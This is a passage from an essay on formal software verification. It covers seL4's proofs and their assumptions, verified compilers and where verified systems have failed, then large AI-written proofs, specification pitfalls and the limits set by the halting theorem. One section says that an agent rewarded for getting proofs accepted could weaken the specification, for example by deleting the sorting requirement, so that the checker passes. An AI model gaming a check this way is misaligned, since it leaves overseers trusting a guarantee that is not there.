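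De Millo and colleagues had also doubted that a proof could be maintained as its program changed. The seL4 team found that this depends on the change. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But a new way to reply to messages, which changed less than 5 percent of the code, took about a year of work to verify because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. Features that affect every other feature are hard to verify as well as to understand.

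Heiser writes that the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of the size of its specification. Dijkstra doubted that understanding programs follows such a law, but there is some evidence that proofs do. Kulkarni's system of 500,000 lines was about 57 times as long as seL4. If its specification were also 57 times as long, a similar proof would take about 36,000 person-years. Dividing the system into 57 modules that people could verify separately would reduce this to about 630. Heiser considers savings of this kind very optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than a single specification for the whole system. seL4 itself is not very modular, since its functions depend heavily on each other.

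### From source code to compiled code

The 2009 proof ended at the C code, so it relied on the compiler to translate that code correctly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had pointed out in 1984 that reading a program's source code is not enough to know what the compiled program does. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor. Without changing the compiler, they used separate tools to prove that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code specifies. The work is automatic, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* and its companion page on assumptions, much depends on choosing the right settings and tools. Some of those tools offer less assurance than Isabelle.

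The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy proved that when his C compiler, CompCert, translates a program, the result behaves as the source code requires, so nobody has to check each program's translation separately.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs whose meaning the language fully defines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one result differed from the others, that compiler had probably made a wrong-code error, silently producing a program that doesn't do what its source code specifies. Most fuzzers have no such check on the answers. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs of various kinds.

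Early versions of CompCert also had a few bugs, all in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the first stage, which turns C into a simpler language. Another came from the description of the processor, which failed to limit the size of a number that had to fit inside an instruction. After Leroy's team fixed the errors that produced wrong code, the researchers used about six years of processor time looking for more and found none. Every other compiler they tested had errors in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Leroy had verified these stages in CompCert, and the researchers found no errors in them.

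### What people have verified today

The proofs about seL4 now run to well over a million lines. The team has proved that the code meets its specification and that the specification has certain security properties, including integrity (a program cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn another program's data without permission). The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the project's news from 2026. The last entry for RISC-V comes from Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

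| Processor type | C code meets the specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes (2026) | No proof listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (2021) |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs) | Yes | No proof listed | No proof listed | No proof listed |

Each seL4 proof applies only to particular settings on particular machines. On x86, the proof does not cover a faster route that the kernel can use for common messages. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, completed a proof of the RISC-V version that limits how much processor time each task can use. No finished proof covers the kernel running on several processor cores at once, though almost every current phone and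 laptop has several. Such a proof would take much more work because it would have to account for the different orders in which the cores could act.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for readers who know nothing about formal verification. The main ones are:

- The processor works as its model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
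- About 340 lines of assembly language, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to the hardware, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast stores that keep copies of recently used data) correctly.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly.
- For confidentiality, programs have no way to pass on information other than those in the model.

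The project team also assumes that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly, but it considers an error in either far less likely than a mistake in the assumptions about the machine.

The proof has an impressive record within these limits. The seL4 Foundation reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a place where the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, fails to do what its specification says. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would predict 10 to 30. The count comes from the project itself, but the code and proofs have been open to anyone since 2014. It also tests Isabelle and the team's model of the C language, because any such bug would have revealed a mistake in one of them.

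Outside those limits, the project has found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and the code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. The security fixes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) affected only unverified configurations or parts of the kernel. But two of the three security flaws reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) also affected verified configurations. One could crash the entire system and was in every earlier version for some 32-bit Arm processors. It was in the cache-management code, which the proof assumes to be correct. The other let one program disturb a value belonging to another when the processor switched between them. The proof also assumes that this switching works correctly.

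In 2009 Klein and colleagues wrote that the kernel could never crash as long as their assumptions held, and that they had only tested its cache management. The 2026 flaw was therefore in a part of the kernel where the team had warned there could be one. Someone looking for flaws in seL4 could have started with what the team had assumed or only tested, and ignored most of the code. A later release in 2026 resulted from such a search. The project had audited the code outside its proofs, and it thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

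The July release also came with a warning to programmers about an overflow like the one in Bentley's binary search. The release let programs on 32-bit machines use memory right up to the highest address, where a common way of checking whether an address lies within a block can fail. The check adds the block's size to its starting address and tests whether the address is below the sum. If a block of 1,073,741,824 bytes starts at 3,221,225,472, the sum is 2^32, which wraps round to 0. No address is below 0, so the check rejects every address in the block. The proof could not protect those programs, because they are outside the kernel.

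### Where other verified systems failed

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree, for example on a customer's current balance. Proofs are especially useful for such systems because their builders must allow for computers that fail and messages that arrive late or out of order. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave customers wrong results.

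| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and other unverified software | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools used for verification | 2 |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, despite spending more than eight months looking. This makes it less likely that the bugs only seemed to cluster at the edges because people looked there. The researchers then wrote tests aimed at the edges, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

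When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges several messages with the router to agree on a key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005 a group of researchers proved that this protocol keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed with their KRACK attack that someone nearby could still make devices misuse the key and so expose some of the traffic. Both proved properties still held during the attack. The model used in the proof did not cover when a device should start using the key, and the attack exploited that gap.

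Processors have similar gaps. They save time by keeping recently used data close at hand and by starting work before they know whether it will be needed. Both techniques affect how long later operations take, and a program that measures those times can sometimes work out another program's secrets. Spectre and Meltdown, the best-known attacks of this kind, became public in January 2018. A proof of confidentiality cannot rule out such attacks if its model of the processor does not represent time. The seL4 Foundation says its model does not capture every way that timing can leak information, so its proof covers what programs can learn from the kernel's memory but not from its timing.

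Fetzer could have predicted some of these failures, since he argued that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine behaves. But most of them involved things a proof could have covered. The Wi-Fi proof could have included the moment when a device starts to use its key, and the seL4 team could in principle verify how the kernel manages caches, since other researchers have already verified code of that kind.

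People therefore still make mistakes when they build verified systems, but the remaining mistakes are in specifications, connections to other software and assumptions about the machine. This is a real gain because these are usually much smaller than the code. Reading seL4's assembly and start-up code at a line a minute would take about 26 hours. But an assumption can be wrong even when every line of code is right, and the Wi-Fi researchers could not have found their error by rereading what they had written, because the error was an omission.

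### The helicopter and the drone

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much protection a verified kernel gives to software that nobody has verified. One project used an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird. The engineers placed seL4, the verified kernel, beneath the existing programs on the helicopter's mission computer so that an attacker who took over one program could not reach the others. They did not try to verify all the software on board. DARPA then gave a team of professional attackers control of one of the less important programs. The attackers could damage that program but could not break out of it or interfere with the flight.

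In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody managed it. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since it covers only what the attackers thought of in the time they had. The cache flaw was already in the kernel's 32-bit Arm code that year, although the drone may not have been exposed to it. But these tests provide some evidence about the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself cannot.

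### Whether the team fully understood its kernel

Klein and colleagues wrote that they could "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". Full understanding also requires knowing why it behaves that way.

The proof is good evidence that they knew this too. Isabelle filled in many small steps, but people had to find the invariants, which are often the reasons the code works. To prove that one quick check is enough before the kernel reuses memory, somebody had to understand why. When a machine finds a proof by itself, people may not understand why the code works.

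They did not have this understanding when they first wrote the kernel. They had designed it to be small and simple, much as Hoare and Wirth advised, and specified it in great detail before writing any C. That simplicity made the proof possible, but through the proof they found that they had misunderstood parts of their own work. They had to correct about 250 design mistakes and 144 defects in the code. Some of the design mistakes came from wrongly believing that something was always true while the kernel was running.

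The team probably understood the C code that runs after start-up, on a machine that behaves like the model, as fully as anyone has understood a program of this size. They understood it as a group, since each person worked on only part of the proof. They did not have that understanding of the kernel as it runs on a real processor. Until July 2026, one sequence of permitted operations crashed some 32-bit Arm machines, so anyone relying on the proof to predict their behavior in every situation would have been wrong.

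Understanding the kernel also doesn't mean understanding the systems that people build on it. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. For example, call waiting and call forwarding can each work correctly and still conflict.

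seL4's specification, code and proofs are public, so a newcomer has better documents than Naur's group B had. Even so, Heiser writes that designing a good system on the kernel takes deep expertise that few people have. Most of the successful products so far came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the university where they teach.

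## Proofs written by machines that no person reads

The seL4 team needed about 20 person-years to prove that one small kernel meets its specification. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved a much weaker property, roughly that a program does not crash, for parts of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verification had previously taken experts years, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Reading them at a line a minute would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work.

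### From a fuzzing test to a theorem

Claude started from tests that people had already written for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on widely used open-source software. Each test is a short program, or entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. Each run of the fuzzer covers one input, and Claude turned each test into a claim about every input at once:

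The test program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program should not access. An assertion is a check that a programmer puts in the code, such as "this count is never negative". No fuzzer could try every input smaller than 64 MB, because each byte has 256 possible values and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

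Suppose a file begins with a byte *n*, which gives the length of a name, followed by the name itself. The program has reserved 16 bytes of memory for the name. A loop counts *i* up from 0 while *i* is less than *n*, and copies one byte into position *i* each time. To show that the program never writes outside the reserved memory, the prover must show that *i* is below 16 at every write. The loop guarantees that *i* is below *n*, so it is enough to show that *n* is at most 16. If an earlier line rejects files with a larger *n*, the proof is complete and covers every file, whatever the other bytes contain.

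Without such a line, *n* can be as large as 255 and the proof cannot be completed. The missing step also shows how to trigger the fault, since a file with *n* = 17 makes the program write one byte past the end of the reserved memory. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that when Claude found real bugs, it corrected the code and wrote new proofs for the corrected version.

A proof attempt can also fail on a correct program because the prover has not found the reason it is safe. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of entry points that Claude could not prove. No one can tell from a failed attempt on one of these whether the program has a fault or Claude missed the argument.

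### Proofs about compiled code

Claude's proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor whose basic instruction set has fewer than fifty instructions. In these proofs, each instruction is a rule that turns one state of the machine into the next. The state includes the registers, which are small stores inside the processor. The prover looks for facts that hold each time the program reaches a certain point, such as "*i* is below 16". Dijkstra did much the same for his remainder program, but the facts in Claude's proofs are about registers and addresses.

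Rocq then checked the proofs. Its kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that does the checking, accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of Rocq's logic. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took.

A proof about compiled code does not assume that the compiler is correct, an assumption the seL4 team had to work to remove. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the main advantage is that nobody has to rewrite existing software in a language designed for verification. But the proofs are long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

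Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, though, and a compiler produces different code for those, so a proof about the RISC-V version does not strictly cover the version on an ordinary laptop. Much of the assurance probably carries over, because a missing length check is a fault on any processor, but an error in the x86 compiler would not show up in the RISC-V code.

### Bugs that fuzzers had missed

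Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, and OpenNET reports that in the process it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина. As with binary search, few tests would use an input that large. Another was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A third depended on the order in which a program handled its files. Claude also found a buffer overflow, a write past the end of reserved memory, in libexpat, a popular library for reading the XML text format. That bug is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The bug total comes from Anthropic, and the curl maintainers' experience is a reason to ask how many of the bugs matter.

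Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard version of Python. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so differed only in edge cases that were already known. The tests were useful despite the proof because they could reveal a mistake in the description of Python that the proof relied on.

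### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A library that decoded every photograph as a black square would pass all of these no-crash proofs, because they don't check whether the output is correct. The proofs also cover only the functions that an entry point calls, and only the ways it calls them. If a test program reads files but never writes them, the code for writing files could be full of faults and the proof would still succeed.

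The limit on input size can also exclude the inputs that trigger a bug. Suppose a test program fills a list with 32-bit numbers taken directly from its input and searches it with Bentley's binary search. An input smaller than 64 MB holds at most about 16 million such numbers, and the midpoint overflows only when a list has more than a billion. Claude could correctly prove that this program never crashes on inputs under 64 MB, even though the faulty line is still there and the search would fail on longer lists.

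EconoTimes lists the other conditions. Each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux in place of the real one. It is also statically linked, so one file contains all the library code it needs. This makes the proof stronger in one respect, because it has to cover that code too. But many real programs load libraries when they start, and a different copy of a library might behave differently. Programs with several threads can also fail in ways that depend on timing, as AWS's three Enactors did.

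For the libraries that Claude had to correct, the proof applies to the corrected code. Users of the old version do not benefit until the maintainers accept and release the change. Anthropic is publishing its proofs for the entry points that needed no changes, along with some components whose correctness the proofs assume, and has invited others to check them.

### Why people trust a proof they have not read

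De Millo and colleagues thought people could only take an unread proof on faith. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the proof checker removes the need for faith. Language models often produce false statements, but he thinks this does no harm when they write proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine and verify, and a reader who trusts it can ignore how a 600,000-line proof was produced.

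Kernels can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), a short item on a news aggregator, mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through a false proof in the summer of 2026. The proof appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The usual protection, described in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to have versions of Lean's kernel written in several programming languages. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and an error in one is unlikely to be in another. The protection is weaker against a mistake in the rules that all the kernels follow.

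Kernel bugs also matter more when a machine writes the proofs. A model that tries step after step until something passes could hit a bug that lets a false step through, without anybody intending it. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug, because they are writing down an argument they already believe.

People also rely on more than the kernel. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that Lean had verified. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, called the runtime, which the proof did not cover. The Ethereum Foundation lists what must be taken on trust in another Lean proof, which is about how a system called SP1 represents RISC-V instructions. The list includes the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translate that description and SP1's code into Lean, and the wording of the theorems.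 Any of these could be wrong even if many kernels accepted the proof, because none of them is a step in it.

### A sorting routine with a valid proof

A model can satisfy an incomplete specification with code that looks more plausible than a function returning an empty list. Suppose somebody asks a model for a sorting routine and a proof that the output is in ascending order. The model writes a loop that goes from the second item to the last, replacing any item smaller than the one before it with a copy of that previous item.

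Given 2, 1, 1, the routine replaces the first 1 with 2, then the second, and returns 2, 2, 2. It is easy to prove that the output is in ascending order. After each step, the part of the list that the loop has passed is in ascending order, because the newest item is at least as large as the one before it. At the end, that part is the whole list. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true.

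A careful reader could add requirements one at a time. The table shows an output for the input 2, 1, 1 that would still pass at each stage.

| Requirement added to the specification | Output that meets every requirement so far |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 5, 5, 5 |
| Every item in it also occurs in the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| Every item in the input also occurs in it | 1, 2, 2 |
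| Each value occurs in it as often as in the input | 1, 1, 2 |

Only the last requirement rules out every wrong answer, and it makes the three before it unnecessary. The fourth would be enough if no value occurred twice. Even the finished specification does not limit how long the routine may take. A routine that tried every possible order of the items would meet it but would be too slow to use on a list of 30.

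Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to move to such questions, though he thinks writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. He is clearly right about sorting, since the finished specification takes two lines. It is less clear that he is right about the French railway payroll, with its 3,000 rates of pay.

### When a machine also writes the specification

People had fairly little to read in Anthropic's project. The no-crash property is the same for every entry point, so they read it only once, along with the models of RISC-V and Linux. The rest is 239 short test programs, which people had mostly written for another purpose. People have more to check when a model also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect examples of how this goes wrong. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with verification,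 so they have an interest in the answer, but most of their examples come from other people's research.

In one example, a tool had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The tool's version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covered no cases. In logic, anything is true of no cases, which made the false statement provable. A software specification fails in the same way if it begins "for every input that is both empty and longer than ten bytes".

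Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code of etcd, a database whose copies on different computers use a protocol called Raft to stay in agreement. Claude returned more or less the model printed in the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, such formal models scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which AI models judging specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones, so asking a second AI model to check the first does not solve the problem.

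Working from compiled code avoids etcd's problem, since nobody has to describe the program. Other projects have to show separately that their description matches the program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of some rules for account balances. The company then proved that the actual C++ function matches the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) covers a tool that proves which language model produced a reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, as definitions and theorems in Lean, and as the code that runs. Anthropic's researchers do not promise that all three agree, so somebody has to read the Lean statements to check.

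June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proofs, warn that developers may feel safer than they are when AI automates specifications, Inc. Russia reports. In the same article, Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but Fonseca's group had a similar experience with verified distributed systems.

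### Two famous theorems

Mathematicians faced the same questions in 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^n + *b*^n = *c*^n when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had turned the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, mostly without supervision. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that the Lean version assumes nothing but "the axioms of mathematics". Anthropic counted 29,511 smaller theorems in the final proof and rechecked them all.

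Specialists had understood Wiles's argument for decades, so the Lean version mainly assured them that it was correct. With the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean version came first. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If true, it limits the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. He had tried to produce a readable version and reached more than 250,000 pages, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

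The next day the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof, Hindustan Times reports. Number theorists still had to confirm that the theorem at the end of the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expected the proof to satisfy him too. But when he asked himself whether he understood it, he answered "Not yet" and added that he had to do the work, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

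Mathematicians usually have less to read than programmers before they can rely on such a proof. Fermat's theorem fits in one sentence, and nobody disputes its meaning. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that software is much messier than mathematics, and that somebody has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. A large body of mathematics can require as much reading, however. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the start-up Axiom used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages, into Lean. Anyone who wants to rely on the whole translation has to check thousands of definitions. The table includes the four-colour theorem, with a line count from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

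| Proof | Lines | Main author of the formal proof | What people must still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (2005) | 60,000 | Georges Gonthier | One statement about maps |
| seL4 (2009) | 200,000 | A team of researchers | The kernel's specification and the model of the machine |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | 13 million | Claude | One statement about whole numbers |
| Stacks Project (2026) | 16 million | Axiom's agents | Thousands of definitions and theorems |
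| Riemann Hypothesis (claimed, 2026) | 17 million | Claude | One statement and the definitions it uses |
| 239 entry points (2026) | 180 million | Claude | The no-crash property, the test programs, and the models of RISC-V and Linux |

The lengths of the proofs are a poor measure of how much each one proves. The seL4 proof establishes far more about its program than the no-crash proofs do about theirs, and nobody had a reason to keep Claude's proofs short.

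### Keeping a proof up to date

Proofs written by people, such as seL4's, have taken a lot of work to keep valid as their programs change. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, is cautious about updating it because the audits take so long.

If a machine can write a new proof, builders no longer need to preserve an old proof when the software changes. Claude wrote new proofs for the libraries it had corrected. Inc. Russia reports that in another project, a researcher and her colleagues used AI to verify Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. Three specialists had earlier spent five months on a similar job. At that price, a team could afford a new proof for every release.

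When a change breaks a proof, an agent that repairs proofs can correct the program, find a better argument, or weaken the specification until the old argument works again. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted has a reason to weaken the statement it has to prove. In the sorting example, it could delete the last line of the table, and the kernel would accept the result. Builders therefore have to keep the specification where the agent cannot edit it, and read every proposed change to it.

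### Assurance or understanding

Kleppmann makes the best case that assurance is enough. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer code proven this way to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". On this view, builders lose little by giving up review, because it was never reliable either. A verification engineer at the security firm zkSecurity holds a similar view about reading the proofs themselves. He describes 20 lines of Lean as cryptic code whose only purpose is to pass the check by Lean's kernel, and he suspects that the ability to read such proofs is becoming obsolete.

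The counterargument is that people learn from the work of proving, even if nobody reads the final text. Tolmach and Klaus observe that formalising a program forces both people and models to be explicit about what it assumes. Category Labs began its proof when it had only a design document. Within a few weeks, before anyone had written the code, its engineers found the first bug in the design while trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees. But those engineers were doing the modelling themselves. When Claude finds an invariant, corrects a bug and finishes the proof alone, the maintainers learn only what they read in the report.

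Anthropic's proofs therefore seem better described as giving builders assurance, and only about one narrow property. They could still help someone who wants to understand the code. A maintainer can ask a language model why the program never writes past the 16 reserved bytes, have it state the answer as a short theorem, and let the kernel confirm it. A language model's ordinary explanations are not checked this way. The maintainer would learn that an earlier line rejects longer names, and would know this for certain within the formal model of the program. The proof would not explain why somebody chose 16 bytes for a name, or show whether customers with longer names have complained.

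## What logic allows a program or its builders to know about code

Claude could not complete proofs for some of the entry points it tried. A better prover would presumably settle many of them, but no prover can settle every question about every program. This fact and several other results from logic rule out much less than people often suggest when they cite them to show that nobody can fully understand software.

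### The halting theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. The halting theorem states that no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it halts. The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey heard a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953, promptly forgot it, and worried for years that it must be long or complicated. Strachey (1965) then published a very short one in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. In more modern notation, it uses this program:

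```
program contrary:
    if halts(contrary):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose `halts` is a checker that is always right. If it answers yes about `contrary`, then `contrary` loops forever, and the answer is wrong. If it answers no, `contrary` stops, and the answer is also wrong. So no such checker can exist.

Turing's 1936 paper, which usually gets the credit for this theorem, proved that no program can decide whether any given program will ever print a certain symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument about halting in 1952. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, had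 a program check a proof of the theorem after suggesting some of the definitions and intermediate steps.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost everything else builders might ask about what a program computes, meaning which answer, if any, it gives for each input. He proved that if some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

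Correct sorting is an example. Take any program Q that needs no input, and build this one around it:

```
program R(list):
    run Q
    return the list in ascending order
```

R sorts correctly if Q halts and never returns anything if Q runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether a program sorts correctly could therefore determine whether Q halts, which the halting theorem rules out. Replacing the last line of R with one that writes outside the permitted memory gives the same result for memory safety.

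Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an `if` or whether every loop has a fixed limit. A checker can easily test for these.

### One method for all programs, and one program

Both theorems are about a single method that has to work for every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program halts or sorts correctly.

It is easy to prove, for example, that binary search always ends. Each round removes at least the middle entry, so the number of entries from `low` to `high` keeps falling, and it cannot fall below zero. A search for the last of ten entries leaves 5, then 2, then 1, then none. Turing described this method of proof in 1949 in his talk on checking a large program, a talk that Hoare later discovered. The proof requires the midpoint to lie between `low` and `high`, but in Bentley's version it could fall outside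 that range.

Programs can also find such arguments, if they may answer "unknown". A tool that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, so a tool's usefulness depends on how rarely it gives that answer. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a tool that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code at a time and reports tests of it on device drivers, the programs that control hardware. Every checker that never gives a wrong answer must fail to decide some programs, including a version of `contrary` built around it. But no program defeats every checker, because someone can always build one that answers correctly for that program.

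A very short program can still be beyond everyone so far:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else:         n = 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every positive whole number. OpenDSA, an online textbook on algorithms, notes that it has halted on every input anyone has tried, but that nobody has proved it always will. The textbook's author has faith that somebody will. The halting theorem gives no reason to doubt this, because it doesn't show that this or any other particular program is impossible to analyse.

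Builders can also avoid such a loop by giving every loop a limit that is fixed before it starts, as one critic of constructability suggested. Their programs then always halt, but this doesn't make correctness automatic. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run Q for *n* steps, and print 1 if Q has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but knowing whether it ever prints 1 requires knowing whether Q ever halts. Builders who want to be sure that a program is correct therefore have to work out why it is correct as they write it, as Dijkstra recommended, instead of relying on a checker to find the reasons afterwards.

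### Real computers are finite

The halting theorem assumes that a program can use unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state, and because each state determines the next, it will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether a program halts by running it for that long.

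The proof with `contrary` does not contradict this. The checker has to store the other program's whole memory and a counter that goes up to 2^n, so it needs roughly 2*n* bits. Since `contrary` contains the checker, it doesn't fit into *n* bits and is not one of the programs the checker has to check.

In principle, then, every question about what a real computer will do has a computable answer. In practice, computing it quickly becomes infeasible because each extra bit doubles the number of states, a problem called state explosion. 300 bits, about enough to store half a line of text, have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, twenty billion times the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states is more than 19 billion digits long.

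The mathematician Gregory Chaitin makes a similar point about time in his lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*. To find out whether a program halts within a year, he says, you can just run it for a year. He concludes, "You only get in trouble with infinity." He is right about what can be computed, but someone deciding whether to install the program needs the answer before the year is over. Wiener's worry that people will understand their machines too late applies to finite machines as well.

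### How to cover states without listing them

People prove things about large programs by grouping states together. Suppose `x` is a 64-bit number that starts at 0, and a user can repeatedly choose to add 4 to it or multiply it by 3. The program crashes if `x` is ever 7. There are 2^64 possible values, but a prover only needs to track whether `x` is even or odd. It starts even, and adding 4 or multiplying by 3 keeps it even. If `x` gets too large and wraps round, it loses a multiple of 2^64, which is also even. So `x` is never 7.

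Suppose the program crashes if `x` is 6. Six is even, so this grouping cannot rule out a crash, and a tool that used it would raise a false alarm. A finer grouping, by the remainder after dividing by 4, shows that `x` is always a multiple of 4 and therefore never 6. Somebody has to find the right grouping, and for programs with unlimited memory, no method can find one for every safe program. If such a method existed, a checker could run it alongside a search for an input that causes a crash. One of the two would always succeed, so the checker could decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible.

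For some programs, there is no useful way to group the inputs. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short number, often 256 bits long, and its designers try to make every bit of the result depend unpredictably on every bit of the file. Suppose a program deletes all its data if the hash of its input equals a certain number. A reader can see this trigger in the code but knows no better way to find an input that sets it off than trying about 2^256 inputs, or roughly 10^77. The reader can understand every line and still not know whether any ordinary-looking file will cause the deletion.

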